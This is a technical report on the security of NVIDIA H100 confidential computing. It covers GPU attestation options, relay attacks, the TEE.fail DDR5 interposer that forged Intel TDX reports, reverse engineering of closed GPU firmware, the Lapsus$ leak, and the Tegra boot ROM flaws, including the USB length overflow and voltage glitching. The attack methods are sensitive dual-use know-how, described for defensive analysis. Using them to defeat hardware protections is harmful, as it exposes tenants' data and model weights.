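A tenant can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks it and returns a signed token with the results. NVIDIA called this the primary method in a 2023 blog post. The tenant can also run the verifier inside the CVM or on another computer it trusts. NVIDIA advises production users to run the local verifier through its software development kit rather than as a standalone program.

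Local verification still depends on NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a program that contacts the company's manifest and OCSP services. For customers whose systems cannot connect to the internet, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores copies of the data from these services on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

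| | NRAS | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who compares the measurements | NVIDIA | The tenant | The customer, on its own premises |
| Who controls the root certificate's key | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Who writes the manifests | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Where revocation answers come from | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, at the time of the check | Stored copies of NVIDIA's answers |

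A tenant that verifies a report locally does not have to accept NVIDIA's verdict on it and can inspect the code that checks it. Google publishes its own verification tool, written in Go, and a second implementation might reveal a bug in the first. But NVIDIA could still certify a fake GPU or issue a manifest for malicious firmware, and neither kind of verifier would detect it.

A verifier that uses stored data will continue to accept a certificate that NVIDIA has revoked since the last update. A tenant has to decide how old this data may be, and a shorter limit means more failed checks when the connection to NVIDIA is down.

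A remote service can also have bugs. CENSUS found one in Intel's equivalent service for CPU attestation and reported it to Intel. CENSUS recommends comparing the values in the service's token with those in the original CPU report, because a customer who skips this check trusts the service instead of the hardware. The same advice makes sense for NRAS.

### A valid report from the wrong machine

Suppose an attacker controls computer A, which has no working protection, and can also use a genuine H100 in computer B. A tenant wants to send model weights to computer A and requests a GPU report from it.

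1. The tenant sends a nonce to computer A.
2. Computer A forwards the nonce to computer B.
3. The H100 in computer B puts the nonce in a report and signs it.
4. Computer B returns the report to computer A, which passes it to the tenant.

| Check | Result | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonce | Pass | The H100 signed the tenant's own number |
| Certificates | Pass | The H100 is genuine |
| Signature | Pass | The H100's AK produced it |
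| Measurements | Pass | The H100 has approved firmware and settings |
| Location of the GPU | No check | The report identifies a GPU but not the server that contains it |

This is a relay attack. A tenant that relies on the GPU report alone sends its weights to computer A, where the attacker can read them.

#### What connects the two reports

The CPU's attestation report is supposed to stop this attack. It contains measurements of the software in the CVM. Unmodified software requests a report from the GPU attached to the CVM. Software modified to fetch a report from another computer would have different measurements, so the tenant would reject it. The two reports are therefore linked only if the CPU's report is genuine and its measurements cover the driver and the verifier.

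The host could also try a relay below the CVM, by attaching a fake card and forwarding the CVM's attestation requests to a real GPU. SPDM is designed to prevent this. During the key exchange, the GPU signs its Diffie–Hellman message with a key from its certificate chain. The fake card doesn't have that key, so it cannot sign a message of its own. If it forwards the real GPU's message instead, it cannot derive the session keys and can only pass encrypted data along.

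This defense works only if the verifier checks the same certificate that the driver used for the encrypted session, because the driver accepts any certificate at first. A reviewer can look for this in the driver's source code.

### The 2025 test on Google Cloud

CENSUS tested both kinds of attestation in April 2025 on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100s. Intel's service was supposed to check the CPU and GPU together, but compatibility problems prevented this from working on Google Cloud. CENSUS connected the two reports itself:

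1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the CVM.
2. The server creates a certificate for encrypted web connections. It then obtains a CPU report that contains the nonce and the certificate's hash.
3. The client checks the CPU report's signature and measurements.
4. The client connects to the server and confirms that it uses the same certificate.
5. The server has NRAS check the GPU and returns the signed token.
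6. The client checks the token and uploads its work over the same connection.

The certificate's hash proves that the client is communicating with the CVM described in the CPU report, but not that the GPU is attached to that CVM. The client has to trust the server program for that, and also for the freshness of the GPU report, since the server chooses the GPU's nonce. If the client chose the nonce, that would fix the freshness problem but not prevent a relay.

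A stronger version of this design would put a hash of the GPU report in the CPU report's 64-byte field for the CVM's own data. The client could then confirm that the CVM had received that exact GPU report. But dishonest software in the CVM could still have obtained the report from somewhere else.

CENSUS concluded that attestation generally worked as intended, with some gaps on the CPU side. It compiled the source code of the Intel program that signs TDX reports and got the same hash as Intel's version. It could not do this for the TDX module, the software that isolates CVMs from the host, because Intel provided no method. Google offered a way to check the CVM's startup firmware against a signed copy but did not publish the firmware's source code.

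The test also showed that a tenant cannot always install the newest driver. Version 565 crashed the CVM's operating system, and the deployment guide specified version 550. A tenant that sets a minimum version has to confirm that its cloud provider's machines can run it.

### TEE.fail and stolen CPU keys

In October 2025, researchers showed that they could forge the CPU's report, which broke the link between the CPU and GPU reports. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster about the work, describes an interposer that they placed between a server and its DDR5 memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

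The interposer records only encrypted data. But Intel's server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so repeated values are visible. The researchers used this repetition to recover a key that Intel's software uses to certify a machine's attestation keys. Intel rated the machine as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign a report for a CVM that did not exist.

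They then relayed an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. They tested this on dstack, a tool from the company Phala Network for running applications under TDX. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection.

Chuang and colleagues used a genuine NVIDIA report and a forged CPU report that made it look as if the GPU belonged to a protected CVM, so they did not need to steal an NVIDIA key or break into a GPU. Better GPU firmware would not have protected the weights, because the tenant sends them to the CVM first.

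The attack is most dangerous on networks that let strangers contribute machines, because a machine's owner can take their time installing an interposer. Tenants of large clouds face a less direct risk. An attacker needs physical access to only one machine, which can be their own, and can then use the stolen key to forge reports for other machines. If the attacker could redirect a tenant's connection to a machine with forged reports, they would not have to enter the cloud provider's building.

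#### How the manufacturers responded

Intel (2025) still considers physical attacks of this type outside the scope of its protection. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations. The researchers had also extracted signing keys from a program inside a CVM on AMD's newest server processors.

The poster includes no response from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's white paper treats interposers as a basic attack that GPU-CC should withstand, but this interposer was on the CPU's memory, which NVIDIA does not control. The H100's memory is inside the chip package, where an interposer cannot easily reach it. A tenant who reads only NVIDIA's threat model could therefore miss the weakest part of the combined system.

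### Defenses and attacks in 2026

A hardware fix is unlikely soon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said it cannot change the memory encryption of current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) also calls waiting for new hardware unrealistic and proposes that organizations vouch for the machines they operate.

Other defenses try to establish where a machine is or who controls it. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are adding checks that a CPU is in a secure cloud, or accepting only particular CPUs known to be in safe places. Large clouds already provide some of the necessary evidence. Rezabek (2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure issues its own attestation tokens, and that Google signs certificates for the virtual security chip in each of its virtual machines. With these methods, the tenant must trust the cloud provider to guard its buildings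 and issue certificates honestly, but need not trust it with the data itself.

Combined attestation has also improved since the CENSUS test. Intel (2026) documents a single procedure for attesting a CVM and its NVIDIA GPUs, covering the H100 and the B200. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a standard format for Azure to show that the CPU, the CVM and the GPUs belong together, so that nobody can substitute one of them. Both reduce the risk that a tenant connects the reports incorrectly, but they don't protect a tenant who accepts a CPU report signed with a stolen key, because an attacker can use that key to sign a false statement in any format.

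Researchers also continue to find attacks that need no physical access. Gu and colleagues cite TELESCOPE, a 2026 attack that leaks encrypted data from TDX by reading performance counters on a neighboring processor core. A CVM and its GPU could both have correct attestation reports during such an attack.

### What a pass proves

If the AK and NVIDIA's signing keys are secret, a pass proves that a genuine NVIDIA GPU produced the report in response to the tenant's nonce, and that the firmware and settings matched values NVIDIA had signed for those versions. The tenant also needs a trustworthy CPU report to conclude that this GPU will process the tenant's data.

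Passing this check shows only that the GPU has the firmware NVIDIA intended, not that the firmware is free of flaws. NVIDIA writes the firmware, signs it and publishes its expected hashes, so a version with an undiscovered vulnerability still produces the hashes in its manifest. If an attacker exploits the vulnerability after the GPU has measured its firmware, the stored hashes remain correct while the attacker's code runs.

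CENSUS's work on Intel's signing program shows how the evidence could be stronger. Anyone can read that program's source, build it, and confirm that its hash matches the one in Intel's release. For the GPU's security processors, a tenant can match the hash to NVIDIA's manifest but has no source code from which to reproduce it.

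## Finding out what the closed firmware does

Outsiders do not have the source code for the firmware on the FSP, GSP and SEC2. They have pieced together what they know from the open code around it, binaries, messages between the driver and the GPU, and patents. They understand the messages much better than the code that handles them.

### What outsiders can read

| Code | Where it runs | What outsiders can get | Encrypted? |
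| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA's kernel driver | CVM | Source code | No |
| nvtrust | CVM or another computer | Source code | No |
| Nova and Nouveau | CPU | Source code | No |
| CUDA user-mode driver | CVM | Binary | No |
| GSP-RM | GSP | Binary, within about 61 MB of GSP firmware for driver 550 | Probably not for the most part |
| GSP-FMC | GSP | Binary | Not established |
| SEC2 firmware | SEC2 | No source, and it is unclear which file contains it on Hopper | Not established |
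| FSP firmware | FSP | No source, but a binary in the board's flash memory | Not established |
| Boot ROMs | Inside the processors | Nothing | Not established |

Someone who owns a card could in principle read the FSP's firmware out of the flash chip. A cloud tenant could not.

NVIDIA declined on its developer forums to document SEC2 and the copy engines further, but it offered to add specifics to its white paper if the user needed more. Nobody replied, and the thread closed automatically after 14 days.

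Some of the files in NVIDIA's open repository are binaries too. On Turing GPUs and the A100, a small boot loader starts FWSEC, the program that begins secure boot. The repository contains this boot loader as a long list of numbers, which the compiler copies into the driver unchanged. According to NVIDIA engineer Timur Tabi, the boot loader has not changed since 2016. Anyone may redistribute it, but they have to disassemble it to understand it.

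#### The size of GSP-RM

GSP-RM is by far the largest piece of firmware that outsiders can obtain. threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* (2021) reports that the GSP firmware file was 34 MB in June 2021 and contained code for the Turing and Ampere generations and for Ampere's successor. The file had grown to 39 MB by driver 515.43.04, according to threedots.ovh. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that the files for three generations totaled 62 MB, while AMD's folder in the same collection held 80 MB for all its GPUs of the previous decade and more.

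If only a quarter of the 39 MB file were code, it would contain at least 2.4 million RISC-V instructions, which normally take up two or four bytes each. NVIDIA also strips the function names from the file, so reverse engineers have to work out what each function does from its instructions and the data it uses.

#### Whether GSP-RM is encrypted

The GSP file is in ELF, the standard format for Linux programs, and ordinary tools can list its sections. This suggests that NVIDIA does not encrypt it, but a file with readable headers can still have encrypted contents.

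Compression gives better evidence, because well-encrypted data looks random and compression programs cannot shrink random data. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, distributes the GSP firmware for driver 550.163.01 as a 36.3 MB download that expands to 60.7 MB. At most about 36 MB of the installed files can therefore be encrypted, unless the compression program found repeated copies of the same encrypted data. Gu and colleagues ran an earlier driver from the same branch on an H100, so the package should include the firmware for the H100's GSP.

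Nertney says NVIDIA began encrypting firmware with the T4, a Turing chip, but does not specify which firmware. It may be the code in the video BIOS or on other processors. A researcher could test each file for encryption by measuring how random the bytes in each section are.

### How envytools decoded the Falcon

GSP-RM runs on RISC-V, a public standard, so any programmer can translate its machine code into readable instructions. The Falcon's instruction set was secret, and outsiders had to work it out before they could read any of its firmware.

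envytools, a project closely tied to the Nouveau driver, did this by reverse engineering GPUs over several generations. Its documentation traces the Falcon back to the G98, a GPU in which it controlled video decoding, and describes five versions of the core. envytools' *ISA* lists 16 general-purpose registers and about a dozen special ones, some of which exist only on Falcons with a cryptography unit. The project also wrote a disassembler, a program that turns machine code into readable instructions. envytools' *envydis and envyas documentation* shows that it covers Falcon versions up to 6 and the cryptography unit's instructions.

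The documentation describes the changes in version 4.1 as unknown and leaves the new features of version 5 for later.

In 2018, the researcher hexkyz began to study the security coprocessor of the Nintendo Switch, which contains a Falcon. In *Je Ne Sais Quoi*, hexkyz and SciresM (2021) recount that part of the console's boot loader was unencrypted. They learned from that part how to start the coprocessor, and extracted from it the firmware that the boot loader sends to the coprocessor. They read the firmware with envytools' disassembler, then combined what they learned with scattered references in NVIDIA's open-source projects.

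NVIDIA's note on Falcon security, which the company announced to Nouveau's developers in 2014, describes how to load heavy-secure code and then says only that "The hardware will validate the signature, and if valid, grant HS privileges." hexkyz and SciresM found that the Falcon switches to a hidden boot ROM, which performs the check while the hardware blocks the host from the Falcon's memory. They could deduce some of what this ROM does from its effects, but knew of no way to read it.

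They also found a setting that makes the Falcon decrypt heavy-secure code with a secret in the hardware before checking it. If NVIDIA uses this kind of encryption for the FSP's firmware, a reviewer could learn little from a copy of the flash memory, even though the FSP's instruction set is public.

### What signed firmware cost Nouveau

Nouveau's developers could write their own firmware for older GPUs. Starting with the GM200, in the second generation of Maxwell GPUs, NVIDIA required signed firmware for important parts of the chip. The developers could still read and change their driver, but their own firmware could not get the access it needed.

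NVIDIA supplied the first signed firmware in February 2016, nearly 17 months after it announced the requirement. Courbot (2016), in *[PREVIEW] GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*, apologized for the delay and said the release would end "a very unpleasant situation for everyone". The release covered only the graphics engine, because the loader, which NVIDIA had built specially for Nouveau, could not start firmware for other processors.

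A change to the Linux kernel by Courbot, an NVIDIA engineer, explains how the driver uses this firmware:

1. The driver collects the firmware and signatures for several Falcons in one block of data.
2. It gives the block to a heavy-secure loader that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The loader copies the block into a protected region of memory.
4. The loader checks the signatures there, so that the driver cannot swap the firmware afterwards.
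5. It loads the firmware onto the Falcons and gives them privileged access.

The missing firmware included the code for the power-management processor, which Nouveau needed to control the fans. In a presentation on Nouveau, Herbst (2016) listed fan control as working up to the first Maxwell chips and missing on later ones. Raising the clock speed without controlling the fan could overheat the card. According to Nouveau's status page, anyone who wants to try raising the clock speed on these GPUs should attach a fan that the GPU does not control.

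| GPU generation | Where power-management firmware comes from | Fan control under Nouveau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Maxwell chips and many older ones | Nouveau | Yes |
| Later Maxwell, Pascal and Volta | NVIDIA would have to supply it | No |
| Turing and later | NVIDIA's GSP-RM | GSP-RM controls the fan |

Maxwell's GTX 900 series and Pascal cards also ran much slower with an open driver. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source* explained that they stayed at their startup clock speed, which was usually very low.

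NVIDIA could have required signatures and still avoided some of these problems by releasing a complete set of firmware on the first day. Courbot's message gives one practical reason for the delay. NVIDIA ships its driver and firmware in one package and can change the messages between them at any time, while Linux has to keep old drivers working for years.

#### Relief through GSP-RM

Since Linux 6.7, Nouveau can use GSP-RM to manage power. This is optional on Turing and Ampere cards and required on the next generation, Ada. It restored fan control and higher clock speeds by having NVIDIA's closed firmware manage both.

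Nouveau's code still has to match the version of GSP-RM it uses, because GSP-RM has no stable interface. Its developers first wrote code for version 535, which they have since deprecated, and later added support for 570.144. If NVIDIA fixes a security flaw in a newer version, they may have to change the driver before they can use it. This matters less for confidential computing, which requires NVIDIA's own driver, but it shows how much control NVIDIA has over every driver that depends on its firmware.

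### The 2022 release of the kernel driver

NVIDIA began publishing the source code of its Linux kernel driver in May 2022, with version 515. The company said that input and reviews from Linux users would improve the driver's quality and security. CUDA and the other user-mode software stayed closed.

NVIDIA had moved much of the driver into GSP-RM during the previous year. The resource manager, which used to run entirely on the CPU, was split into a part on the CPU and a much more powerful part on the GSP. NVIDIA credits this split with making the release possible. According to its installation notes, the open driver cannot support GPUs before Turing because they have no GSP.

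NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* gives a technical reason for moving driver code to the GSP, which can reach the GPU's internal hardware with less delay than the CPU can. One could also conclude that NVIDIA opened the driver only after moving the valuable code out of it. Reviewers can now read the part of the driver that runs on the CPU, but the part that moved to the GSP has become harder to study. A researcher can use a debugger to follow even a closed driver on the CPU instruction by instruction, but can't do this on an H100's GSP.

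The release also exposed the interface between the driver and GSP-RM. The driver needs a definition of every command it can send, so its source and NVIDIA's development kit reveal the commands' names and formats. Gu and colleagues extracted 1,588 command types this way. A command's name often shows what GSP-RM can do, but not whether the firmware checks the command's parameters correctly.

NVIDIA has published the driver code that operates SEC2, but the firmware that runs on SEC2 is still closed. The two are easy to confuse. vengineer's blog post *NVIDIAがGPUのKernel Modulesを公開したので、ソースコード解析をしてみる(その4)*, for example, links to the driver code and calls it SEC2's source code.

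NVIDIA publishes a snapshot of the source, taken from a larger private codebase, with each driver release. Individual changes may not appear separately, so a reviewer looking for an unannounced security fix has to compare two whole versions and guess why each line changed. The driver, firmware and CUDA must also come from the same release, so a researcher cannot use an old, well-studied GSP-RM with a new driver.

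### Nova's documentation

Nova gives the clearest public account of how these processors start, and NVIDIA employees wrote part of it. Fernandes (2025), in *[PATCH v3 7/7] Documentation*, describes the Falcon's modes, memory and boot ROM. Courbot submitted this documentation to Linux nine years after supplying Nouveau's signed firmware.

The page and the Linux kernel documentation on FWSEC both say that all their information comes from public sources, such as NVIDIA's open driver and Nouveau. The engineers who wrote them may know the closed design, but they have written down only what an outsider could already have found. Their knowledge probably still helps, because they are less likely than an outsider to misread the public code.

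The Linux kernel documentation on the FSP, written for driver developers, covers the messages that start the GPU and read its settings. It does not explain what a GPU-CC tenant most needs to understand, which is how the GPU derives its attestation key, sets up its memory firewalls and wipes memory between tenants.

Nova's developers know some details of the firmware only as numbers. The driver must reserve enough GPU memory for GSP-RM, which needs more on Hopper than on earlier chips. A 2026 change to the driver, *[PATCH v12 05/22] gpu*, concerns the calculation of this amount, which uses a constant from NVIDIA's published headers. The developers can copy the constant, but they would have to study the firmware itself to find out why it needs that much memory.

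Nouveau has also become less independent of NVIDIA. Ben Skeggs, one of its main developers, worked at Red Hat when he approved the 2016 change for signed firmware. By 2025 he was at NVIDIA, where he wrote Nouveau's support for Hopper and Blackwell. In Tabi (2025), in *[PATCH 00/60] add support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, another NVIDIA engineer arranged the firmware for that support. The open drivers benefit from this help, but a reviewer should not treat Nova, Nouveau and NVIDIA's driver as three independent confirmations of a claim.

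### How Gu and colleagues studied the H100

Gu and colleagues could not watch the GPU's firmware run, so they added code to NVIDIA's kernel drivers to record which functions ran, which processor each message was for and which key protected it. They then rebuilt the drivers and ran them in a CVM. To find out what the host could see, they copied the shared memory from the hypervisor and compared it with the recorded messages.

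CUDA required a different method because its source is closed. An earlier project called PipeLLM had found that CUDA encrypts data with OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library. Gu and colleagues replaced OpenSSL with a modified copy:

1. CUDA asks Linux for an encryption function by name.
2. Linux normally finds the function in the standard OpenSSL library. The researchers told it to load their own version first.
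3. CUDA calls the modified function and passes it a key and some data.
4. The function records the call and then encrypts the data as usual.
5. The researchers compare the recorded key with the session keys that the kernel driver derived.

They also wrote a small test program that allocated GPU memory, copied data and started a calculation. It called CUDA's low-level driver functions directly, which let them match each recorded event to one operation.

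This method reveals only what CUDA does through OpenSSL or the open drivers. If CUDA writes a pointer or a launch setting directly into shared memory, no modified function records it.

The researchers then used NVIDIA's patents and papers, along with a 2023 conference talk, to infer which processor does which job. A patent may cover several possible designs, so a patent in which SEC2 does a job is weak evidence that SEC2 does it on an H100.

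#### Which conclusions they observed

| Conclusion | Evidence | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver encrypts the contents of commands to the GSP but not their headers | Driver records and a copy of shared memory | Observed |
| CUDA obtains its own keys for SEC2 and the copy engines | Calls to the modified OpenSSL library | Observed |
| The host can read far fewer registers in GPU-CC mode | Reads of the whole register space | Observed |
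| The FSP checks GSP-FMC's signature | The driver sends the signature, and public documents describe the check | Inferred |
| SEC2 rejects altered commands | The driver signs the commands | Inferred |
| SEC2 creates the CPR | NVIDIA's patents | Inferred |
| CUDA encrypts its launch settings | These settings need protection | Speculation, as the researchers say themselves |

Gu and colleagues inferred, rather than observed, the checks that the system's security depends on. They recorded the driver as it signed commands and saw SEC2 carry them out, but SEC2 would have behaved the same way if it ignored the signatures. To observe the check, they would have had to change a signed command and see SEC2 refuse it. They do not report such a test, though the open driver would make it fairly easy to try.

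The claim that SEC2 cannot encrypt is also less certain than it appears. The lack of keys for data coming back from SEC2 shows only that the driver does not receive encrypted messages from it. The hardware might still support encryption that the firmware does not use.

None of this makes the study unreliable, because its best-supported findings concern leaks, which a researcher can demonstrate from outside by reading the exposed data. Showing that a protection works is harder, because one successful run is weak evidence of how the processor would respond to an attacker.

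Gu and colleagues do not describe any attempt to disassemble GSP-RM. That would be a natural next step, since the file is available and probably readable. Disassembly could show how GSP-RM handles malformed commands, and perhaps whether its code contains any trace of the attestation partition. It would not reveal anything about the boot ROMs.

### The 2022 Lapsus$ theft

Attackers may know more about the firmware than reviewers do. In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's servers. According to Digital Trends, the group claimed it had been inside for about a week and had copied 1 TB of data, including "everything about falcon", documentation and private development tools.

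NVIDIA confirmed that the attackers had taken some of its intellectual property, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online*. The group tried to make NVIDIA remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its gaming cards. In return, it offered to forget about a large folder called "hw", presumably short for hardware.

Lapsus$ then released part of the data. Video Games Chronicle's *A hacker group has reportedly stolen Nvidia's DLSS source code* described a 75 GB download with more than 400,000 files, and images that appeared to show employees' passwords.

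The stolen data probably included firmware source code. Lapsus$ said it did, NVIDIA confirmed a theft, and people who examined the first files told reporters that the files appeared to match the group's claims. It is less clear which firmware the data included. NVIDIA announced the H100 the following month, so its engineers must already have written much of the chip's early firmware, but none of these reports identifies Hopper security code in the leak.

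The leak included two expired NVIDIA certificates, which criminals used to sign malware so that Windows would treat it as NVIDIA software. GPUs do not use those certificates to check firmware, and the reports do not mention the private keys that sign GPU firmware. Companies normally keep such keys in hardware that signs files without revealing the key, but NVIDIA has not published how it stores its own.

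Someone with NVIDIA's firmware key could sign malicious firmware that any affected GPU would accept. Someone with only the source code would still need to find a flaw, but could search for it much faster than a person reading millions of unnamed instructions.

How long stolen source code stays useful also depends on whether NVIDIA can update the firmware built from it. NVIDIA has released many versions of GSP-RM since 2022 and may have fixed or rewritten the code that leaked. But it cannot change the boot ROM in an H100 it has already made. If the thieves took the source for that ROM, it will be useful to attackers for as long as anyone uses the chip.

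Honest reviewers cannot easily use the leak. Nouveau's developers would risk a copyright claim if they used NVIDIA's stolen code, and a company would struggle to publish an audit based on it. The theft may therefore have exposed the code to criminals and foreign intelligence services but not to customers. A tenant should assume, when judging the GPU's security, that a capable attacker has read some of its source code.

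### Proofs and internal attackers against outside review

NVIDIA relies on SPARK proofs and its own offensive security team to find flaws. Few outsiders could match the team's access to source code, design documents and engineers who can answer questions. The team found the RISC-V trap-handler weakness, which was in a public specification.

Publishing source code also does not guarantee that anyone checks it carefully. The Heartbleed bug let attackers read secrets from servers' memory, and it remained in OpenSSL for about two years even though the code was public and millions of websites depended on it. A proof that covers every possible input could have ruled out this type of error from the start.

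Gu and colleagues, arguing from the customer's position, identify three obstacles to verifying GPU-CC: NVIDIA does not publish specifications, most of the code is closed, and the system is complicated. They object that nobody outside the company can tell how good NVIDIA's internal work is, but they do not claim that it is poor.

The proofs show the difficulty. To confirm that a proof applies to the firmware in an H100, an outsider would need:

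1. The source code, including any C or assembly code that the proof does not cover.
2. The specification, to see which properties NVIDIA chose to prove.
3. The tools and settings, to run the proof again.
4. A way to build the source and obtain the same binary that the GPU measures.

NVIDIA publishes none of these for the GPU's security processors. Without the specification, an outsider cannot tell whether "formally verified" means the stronger or the weaker kind of proof.

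NVIDIA's internal testing is also hard to evaluate. Outsiders can count the flaws that NVIDIA discloses, but they don't know how many its team found before release, which processors the team tested, or whether managers delayed a product to fix a serious flaw. A low number of disclosures could mean that the code is good or that few people have been able to examine it.

The two approaches are compatible. NVIDIA already says that outside review improves the security of its kernel driver, and the same reasoning applies to its firmware, which has greater privileges. NVIDIA could let an independent laboratory examine the source code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the results. Customers would have to trust the laboratory, but they would no longer depend only on NVIDIA.

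Publishing the source of a few small programs might help more than a partial release of GSP-RM. GSP-FMC would be a good choice, since it decides whether to run GSP-RM and presumably contains much less code. If NVIDIA also let others reproduce the binary, anyone could read how GSP-FMC checks a signature and confirm that the same program appears in an H100's attestation report.

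## The Tegra boot ROM flaws and what they show about unfixable code

Outsiders have no copy of the boot ROM in the H100's FSP, so they cannot check it for mistakes. They do have the boot ROMs from two generations of Tegra, NVIDIA's family of chips that combine a CPU, a GPU and other circuits for consoles, tablets and cars. Researchers found a flaw in each ROM that lets someone with physical access take over the chip through its USB port. NVIDIA could not fix either flaw in chips it had already sold.

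### The length error in the Tegra X1

The boot ROM is the first code a Tegra X1 runs. It runs on a small ARM core, the Boot and Power Management Processor, before the main CPU starts, and normally loads a signed bootloader from the device's storage. If it finds none, or if someone holds down certain buttons while switching the device on, it enters a recovery mode and waits for commands over USB. Factories use this mode to install a device's first software and to rescue devices that no longer start. The ROM accepts only recovery commands signed with a key that the device's manufacturer holds (Lu, 2022, *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*).

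USB also involves routine requests that nobody signs. For example, a computer can ask a device for its status. The request includes a 16-bit length, which is the most data the computer will accept, and the device should reply with the smaller of two numbers:

bytes returned = min(bytes requested, bytes available)

A status reply is 2 bytes long. If the computer asks for 65,535 bytes, the largest number that fits in 16 bits, it should still get 2.

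The Tegra X1 could return far more. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Temkin traced the error to three types of request for which the ROM set "bytes available" to whatever length the computer requested. When the computer requested 65,535 bytes, the formula compared that number with itself. The comparison also came too late, because the ROM had already copied that many bytes into a much smaller buffer.

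The extra data overwrote the stack, where a program keeps the addresses to return to after each subtask. The ROM stored incoming commands in memory before checking their signatures, so some of this data came from the attacker, who could choose what the processor ran next. Larger programs have defenses against this, such as a test for a damaged stack or a ban on running data as code. The ROM had neither, apparently to save space and keep the code simple.

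The mistake was in ordinary USB code that ran alongside the signature check, so exploiting it did not require breaking the check. SPARK's weaker kind of proof would have exposed the mistake, but NVIDIA did not try SPARK until late 2018, long after it had designed this chip.

### Control before the locks

Just before the boot ROM starts the bootloader, it hides part of itself and blocks access to the keys in the chip's fuses. Later software cannot undo these locks, so a bug in the operating system should not expose the keys.

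The USB flaw gives an attacker control before the ROM sets the locks. Temkin's demonstration program displayed information from a Nintendo Switch's fuses and the protected part of its ROM. An attacker can also start any program on the main CPU with the highest privileges. Every later signature check then depends on software the attacker has chosen.

The attack leaves the device's storage unchanged. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* points out that the console's existing software therefore cannot detect it afterwards. The attacker has to repeat it over USB each time the device starts.

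### Discovery and disclosure

Katherine Temkin, of the console-hacking group ReSwitched, named the attack Fusée Gelée. Another such group, fail0verflow, found the same flaw independently and called its version ShofEL2. According to fail0verflow, the bug was so obvious that several people had found it separately, and the ROM contained many others.

fail0verflow reported the flaw to Google, because many Android devices used Tegra chips, and gave it 90 days. The deadline was April 25, 2018. Temkin planned to publish full details on June 15, or earlier if another group released an exploit. A group called Team Xecuter was already advertising a product that seemed to use the same flaw, and Temkin argued that owners should know as much about the risk as the people selling exploits.

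Someone else published the flaw two days before fail0verflow's deadline. On the same day, The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) still listed June 15 as the release date for the details. Both groups then released their work early.

The flaw's identifier is CVE-2018-6242. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists "some" Tegra processors released before 2016 as affected, but Temkin believed the flaw affected every Tegra before the X2. Affected devices included the Switch, Google's Pixel C tablet, NVIDIA's Shield and some Cisco equipment. An attacker needs access to the device's USB connection and has to restart the device in recovery mode. Cisco (2018) confirmed that nobody could exploit the flaw over a network.

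### Why only new chips could fix it

NVIDIA could correct small mistakes in the Tegra's boot ROM with ipatches, which the factory stores in the chip's fuses and the ROM applies. But the factory also sets a fuse that locks the finished product and blocks further ipatches. Temkin therefore proposed no repair for devices already sold, and suggested that owners switch to other devices where possible. New devices could ship with another ipatch or a revised chip.

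Cisco partly addressed the flaw in its own products with an update that permanently disables recovery mode. The faulty code is still in the chip, but an attacker can no longer reach it in the usual way. Nintendo tried to rebuild trust in existing consoles with the TSEC, the Tegra's security coprocessor.

The flaw can also help owners. In 2022, Lu used it to repair a 2015 Shield TV that no longer booted. Normally only NVIDIA could have done this, because the recovery commands needed its signature.

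A flaw in the bootloader, the next program to run after the boot ROM, can be just as damaging but is much easier to fix. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit* describes a 2019 attack that used a bootloader flaw to completely defeat secure boot on every Tegra device released by then except the Switch. NVIDIA could issue a corrected bootloader because it is stored in rewritable memory. NVIDIA's newer Jetson computer modules had a similar problem, and ONEKEY's *Security advisory secure boot bypass on NVIDIA Jetson for Linux* lists software releases that fix it.

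The research organization MITRE treats unpatchable roots of trust as a distinct threat and uses the Tegra X1 as an example. MITRE's *TID-220* warns that owners may have to replace such devices. That would be expensive for a cloud company with thousands of GPUs.

### What happened to the Tegra X2

NVIDIA said in its security notice 4660 that CVE-2018-6242 did not affect its GPUs or the Tegra X2. Temkin also thought the X2 was immune. Both were right about that flaw, but the X2 had other serious weaknesses.

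#### Voltage glitching in 2021

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* describes a second, undocumented way to start the X2 chip, found by reading the unprotected part of the boot ROM on a purchased development kit. NVIDIA uses this mode for testing. It accepts a program over a serial connection and runs the program without checking a signature. Fuses turn the mode off in products on sale, and a short piece of code reads the fuses each time the chip starts.

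The researchers attached a transistor to one of the chip's power lines and used it to cut the voltage for an instant during that check. An automated search for the right moment took about eight hours. After that, they could turn on the test feature in less than ten seconds, usually less than two.

The researchers copied the whole boot ROM and the keys from the fuses, then used them to decrypt the next program in the boot sequence. The attack is fast enough that someone could hide a small circuit inside a device to repeat the glitch at every start. NVIDIA reproduced the attack, confirmed that it worked on the X2 and earlier chips, and said that all newer Tegras had countermeasures. For existing products, it suggested covering the power lines with tough epoxy or metal shielding.

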